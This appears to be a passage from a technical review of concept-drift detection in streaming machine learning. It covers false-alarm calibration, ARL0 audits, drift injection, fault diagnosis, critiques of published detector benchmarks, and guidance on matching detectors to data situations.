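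Estimating a false-alarm rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.96²p(1 − p)/e² independent runs. For a rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0099/0.000025, or about 1,500 runs.

| Quantity to estimate | Margin | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 1 percentage point | about 1,800 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 0.5 percentage points | about 1,500 |
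| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 0.05 percentage points | about 15,000 |
| ARL0 | 10% of its value | about 380 |

The last row assumes a constant chance of a false alarm, which makes the standard deviation of the run lengths about equal to their mean. For an ARL0 of 10,000, those 380 runs would take about 3.8 million observations. A smaller audit can still reveal large faults. If the detector has the intended false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance that 10 or more of 100 runs end in a false alarm is less than one in a million. But a small audit can't confirm a low rate, since ten runs without an alarm are consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

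The monitoring-by-betting study stopped runs without an alarm at 100,000 steps and counted them as alarms at that point, so its average run lengths are lower bounds. If the chance of a false alarm is constant, dividing the total number of observations by the number of actual alarms removes this bias. For example, if the true ARL0 is 10,000 and every run stops by 5,000 observations, about 39% of runs end in an alarm and the average length is about 3,900. Dividing 3,900 by 0.39 gives the correct 10,000.

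Short streams can hide a poor ARL0. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy detector may need to raise no more than one false alarm per 5,000 observations, and note that many studies use streams too short for realistic conditions. A detector with an ARL0 of 5,000 has an 82% chance of raising no alarm in 1,000 drift-free observations, but one with an ARL0 of only 1,000 still has a 37% chance.

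### Comparing the results with the intended behaviour

In *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, Cobb and colleagues measure miscalibration as the gap between the achieved and intended ARL0, divided by the intended ARL0. An achieved ARL0 of 300 for a target of 600 scores 0.5. The direction of the error also matters, because a detector that raises alarms too often can score at most 1, however frequent its alarms, while one that raises them too rarely can score higher. For example, a detector with three times the intended run length scores 2.

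A detector can also have the right average run length even though its chance of a false alarm changes over time. Cobb and colleagues therefore compared 50,000 drift-free run lengths with a geometric distribution, which run lengths follow when that chance is constant. As a quick check, half of the run lengths should be below 69% of the mean, and a tenth below about 11%.

If the detector produces p-values, they should be uniformly distributed when there is no drift, with 5% below 0.05 and half below 0.5. In a one-sided test, too many p-values near both 0 and 1 suggest that the assumed spread is too small, and too few near both suggest that it is too large. An excess at only one end suggests that the baseline is wrong. The p-values should come from separate windows, because overlapping windows share data.

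With 1,000 p-values, a gap of more than about 0.043 between the observed and expected cumulative shares is significant at the 5% level. This comparison is weak in the extreme tail, where strict thresholds lie, so the team should count the smallest p-values separately. Error counts can't give exactly uniform p-values, so it is not a fault that the classifier with a 10% error rate has p-values of 5% or less in only 4.0% of windows.

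### Injecting drifts and comparing delays

Once the false alarms are acceptable, the team injects drifts of known size at random times. Cerqueira and colleagues describe four ways to do this: dropping some records of one class, relabeling one class as another, rearranging the features, or dropping records in which one feature is above its median. For a gradual drift, the probability of altering a record rises steadily from 0 to 1.

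A simpler test works for a detector that monitors only errors. To raise the error rate from p to q, the team changes a fraction (q − p)/(1 − p) of the correct predictions into errors. For example, raising the rate from 10% to 20% means changing 11% of the correct predictions. The test should include several sizes of drift, because a detector may find every large drift but miss the small ones.

Delays are comparable only between detectors with the same ARL0, because raising a detector's threshold increases both its ARL0 and its delays. Cobb and colleagues point out that a detector whose ARL0 exceeds its target is penalised twice in an ordinary comparison, for missing the target and for its longer delays, so they also compared detectors over a range of run lengths. Average delays should always be reported with the share of missed drifts, since an average over detected drifts alone favours a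 detector that finds only the easy ones.

### Diagnosing the fault

The total number of false alarms grows with time for any detector with a finite ARL0, so the symptoms in the table are changes in how often false alarms occur.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms become more frequent as the stream gets longer | The assumed variance keeps shrinking although the statistic depends mainly on recent data, as in DDM-OCI | Compare the measured and assumed spread after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations |
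| They cluster after a start or reset | The baseline comes from too few observations | Wait longer before testing, or include the baseline's sampling error |
| They are more frequent when errors are rare | The normal approximation fails for small counts | Use exact probabilities |
| They are more frequent with small batches | Some bins are nearly empty, or the cut-off ignores sample size | Merge bins and recalculate the threshold |
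| They increase with the number of features | There is no correction for multiple tests | Divide the error rate among the features |
| They come in runs and disappear after shuffling | Observations depend on each other | Monitor residuals, or calibrate on long blocks |
| They occur at the same hour or on the same weekday | The reference data lack part of a normal cycle | Extend the reference period |
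| No alarms occur, even for large injected drifts | The assumed spread is too large, or there are too few shuffles for the chosen level | Compare the measured spread with the assumed one, and calculate the smallest possible p-value |

The shuffling in the sixth row helps diagnose the problem but does not fix it. Drift in the supposedly stable data can cause the same symptom, so the team should also plot the data over time.

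### What the comparative studies found

Few published comparisons include such an audit. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru et al., 2022) compared five detectors that monitor errors, each paired with five classifiers, against three that compare input distributions. The data were three artificial streams, each with ten random seeds, plus the Electricity data and a week of flight records.

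On the artificial streams with abrupt drift, ADWIN found every drift in the first affected batch and raised no false alarms, while DDM and EDDM (a variant of DDM that monitors the distance between errors) missed every drift. With one class twice as common as the other, ADWIN still raised no false alarms, but its average delay grew to about 80% of the test batches. HDDM_W, the weighted version of HDDM, flagged every drift-free batch on the two imbalanced streams where it was tested.

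ADWIN's perfect score is based on very little data. Each artificial stream had only two drift-free test batches, or 20 across the ten seeds. Having no false alarms in 20 independent batches is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. The flight data also had two drift-free days, and most detectors flagged both. The drift in the flight data was the weekend, which would have counted as part of a normal cycle if the reference data had covered more than a Monday and a Tuesday.

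The false positive rate of error-based detectors rose to as much as 100% when a gradual drift took 10,000 or 20,000 records. A drift's length can't affect alarms raised before it starts. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been early detections, because MOA, the program that generated the streams, blends the old and new concepts both before and after a central point.

Cerqueira and colleagues' 2026 benchmark is much larger, covering 14 detectors, seven real datasets and four kinds of injected drift, with 50 trials for each combination. They shuffled the data to remove existing drifts, which also removed any dependence over time. For each dataset, they tuned the detectors on the other six to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is highest at 1. The table gives average F1 scores for abrupt drifts. SEED is related to ADWIN, and ABCD can monitor either errors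 or inputs.

| Detector | Records dropped by feature value | Features rearranged | One class made rarer | One class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ABCD on errors | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ABCD on inputs | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Cerqueira and colleagues recommend SEED and STEPD when the kind of drift is unknown, and ABCD when false alarms would do serious harm. They attribute much of STEPD's success to tuning. GMA, a moving-average detector, found at least 97% of drifts, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct.

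The benchmark reports false alarms but doesn't equalise them between detectors. Precision also depends on the length of the stream, because each stream contains only one drift. A detector that always catches the drift with one alarm and raises a false alarm every 10,000 records would have a precision of about 55% on the shortest dataset, with 8,563 records, and about 9% on one with 100,000. A low F1 score is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is wrong.

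Cerqueira and colleagues found that tuning didn't help Page–Hinkley or EWMA (the detector ECDD), but this may not mean, as they suggest, that the detectors have fundamental limitations. In their results on relabelled Electricity data, Page–Hinkley scored 0.78 with the classifier OzaBoost and at most 0.06 with four others. They tuned EWMA's weight λ and minimum number of observations, but not the control limit that sets its ARL0.

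Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 methods at default settings on six artificial and two real streams. They measured only AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so their results don't include false-alarm rates or detection delays. On the gradual versions of two artificial streams, Sine and Mixed, all 11 detectors paired with a single classifier scored between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An adaptive random forest, which combines many trees and replaces those that perform poorly, scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on the same streams.

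In the real-data results, five of the window-based detectors have exactly the same scores as the five control-chart detectors, in the same order, on both datasets and with both classifiers. Even an unusually low score of 0.38 appears for both FTDD and KSWIN. This is probably a copying mistake, so these results are poor evidence for choosing between detectors.

Oda equalised false alarms by setting each detector to raise none on the calibration streams. Neither DDM nor EDDM had such a setting in the range tested. ADWIN did, but it missed 60% of the drifts in SEA. A betting test also raised no false alarms, but its delay was about 20% longer. However, the evaluation used only ten seeds per kind of stream, so the actual false-alarm rates could still differ considerably.

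| Study | Reports false alarms | Equalises them before comparing detectors |
|---|---|---|
| *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* | Yes, from very few drift-free batches | No |
| Cerqueira and colleagues | Yes | No, tunes for F1 |
| Khan and Sadaoui | No | No |
| Oda | Yes | Yes, at zero observed false alarms |
| Cobb and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in additional experiments |

### Should false-alarm control be the goal?

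Some researchers doubt that a detector meant to keep a model accurate should aim for a controlled false-alarm rate. Wang and Abraham cited evidence in 2015 that false alarms may harm accuracy less than late detections, and two recent papers go further.

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* argues that designers should choose thresholds to maximise the model's accuracy, and proves that perfect detection may not do this. In one example, a new concept appears for only a single record. A perfect detector triggers retraining twice, while a model whose detector misses the change makes at most one wrong prediction. But this argument is about when to retrain, and a team can accept that an alarm is genuine and still wait to see whether the change lasts before retraining.

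The paper also proves that no fixed threshold is best for every stream, by comparing the brief change with a permanent one. Reacting quickly helps if the change is permanent but hurts if it is brief. A threshold that changes based only on past data has the same problem. The two streams are identical up to and including the first record of the new concept, so such a threshold would lead to the same decision at that record in both.

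Another theorem is that the best changing threshold is at least as accurate as the best fixed one, which is true by definition because a fixed threshold is a special case of a changing one. The proof that a changing threshold can be strictly better relies on choosing the best threshold for each part of the stream in hindsight, which a live detector can't do.

The paper's practical method, Dynamic Threshold Determination (DTD), doesn't need hindsight. After an alarm, it runs three models side by side: one adapted to the previous block of data, one adapted to the current block, and one left unadapted. It keeps whichever performs best over the next few blocks. If that is the unadapted model, DTD treats the alarm as false and raises the threshold. If it is the model adapted to the previous block, DTD lowers the threshold.

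On flight-delay data, HDDM_W raised 36 alarms and the classifier was right 48.6% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. With DTD, there were 3 alarms and accuracy was 58.3%. Fewer alarms therefore went with higher accuracy in the paper's main example, so it is not evidence against controlling false alarms. DTD also improved accuracy in most other comparisons, but when the classifier learned only after alarms, it lowered the accuracy of HDDM_A (the version of HDDM that uses plain averages) on the flight data from 55.6% to 52.2%.

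The comparison used thresholds from the detectors' original papers, not the best fixed threshold for each stream, so it doesn't show that a changing threshold beats a well-chosen fixed one. DTD also selects the best of three models after each alarm, which could improve accuracy even if the threshold never changed.

Gower-Winter and colleagues object more broadly that detecting drift from windows is an ill-posed problem, because what a detector finds depends on how the designer selects and divides the data. In their example, the mean of a normal variable rises in small steps from 0 to about 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting the window in the middle gives two broad distributions, neither of which matches the distribution at the start or the end.

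In this example, the split distorts the estimated distributions, which is a good reason to distrust a detector's estimate of how large a drift was or when it began. But every split shows a change, because the averages of the two parts always differ by about 5 standard deviations of a single observation, so the example is no reason to distrust a detector's finding that the data changed.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also argue that nobody can verify most alarms, because real streams rarely come with known drift dates, and they are right about individual alarms. Better accuracy after retraining doesn't prove drift either, as the Electricity results show. But a team can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate without verifying any live alarms, by running the detector many times on data believed to be drift-free. If those data contain an unnoticed drift, the estimate will usually be too high.

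Their experiments compare methods on 11 real or partly real streams. The table gives median ranks for two simple classifiers, where lower is better. D3 trains a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and signals drift if that classifier succeeds.

| Adaptation | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 13 |
| Reset on a schedule | 12 | 13 |
| Reset after a DDM alarm | 14 | 9 |
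| Reset after an ADWIN alarm | 16 | 12 |
| Reset after a D3 alarm (Hoeffding-tree version) | 9 | 9 |

Forests of many trees did better than all of these. An adaptive forest with built-in drift detectors had a median rank of 2, while an online forest without detectors and an ordinary random forest retrained regularly on all past data each had a rank of 3. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than drift detection, though they accept that detection has some use and want detectors to show where and how the data changed. The ranks support their conclusion, but D3 also did better than scheduled resets with both simple classifiers.

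Much of the dispute comes down to the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm costs F, each observation of delay costs c, and a drift occurs every D observations on average. With an ARL0 of γ, false alarms cost about F/γ per observation. If the delay is close to its theoretical minimum of ln(γ)/I, where I is the average evidence per observation, delays cost about c ln(γ)/(ID) per observation. The total cost is lowest at

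γ = FID/c.

For a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, I is 0.044 and each observation of delay adds 0.1 errors on average. Suppose such a drift occurs every 100,000 predictions. If the model retrains automatically and a false alarm does as much harm as one wrong prediction, the best ARL0 is about 44,000. If an engineer has to investigate and a false alarm does as much harm as 50 wrong predictions, the best ARL0 is about 2.2 million. In both cases, the team needs a detector whose actual ARL0 is close to the value it chose.

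### Matching the detector to the situation

A stream can fit several rows of this table, in which case the detector has to meet all the corresponding conditions.

| Situation | Suitable detectors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels arrive quickly | A moving average or CUSUM of errors, with simulated limits | With independent errors, the null distribution depends only on the error rate, so simulation can cover every case |
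| Labels are few or late | A risk monitor that combines a small labelled sample with artificial labels | The true labels correct the bias in the artificial ones |
| There are no labels | QT-EWMA or another test of the inputs | It can control false alarms without labels, but can't detect a change in the labelling rule alone |
| Errors are rare | An exact test on full counts, or a betting test with a cautious baseline | Neither uses the normal approximation, which is poor for small counts |
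| There are many features | A joint test plus corrected tests of single features | The joint test can find changes in how features relate, while single tests are better at finding a change in one feature |
| Observations depend on each other | A monitor of residuals, with thresholds calibrated on long blocks in time order | Ordinary permutation and most simulated limits assume that order doesn't matter |
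| There is little reference data | QT-EWMA-update | Its thresholds allow for the size of the reference sample, and its estimates improve as data arrive |
| False alarms are very costly | A betting test with a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, restarted with shrinking stakes | The limit holds however long monitoring lasts, and the restarts reduce the delay for late drifts |
| Retraining is cheap and labels are plentiful | Scheduled retraining, with a detector only if it improves on the schedule | Regular retraining can match or beat retraining after alarms |
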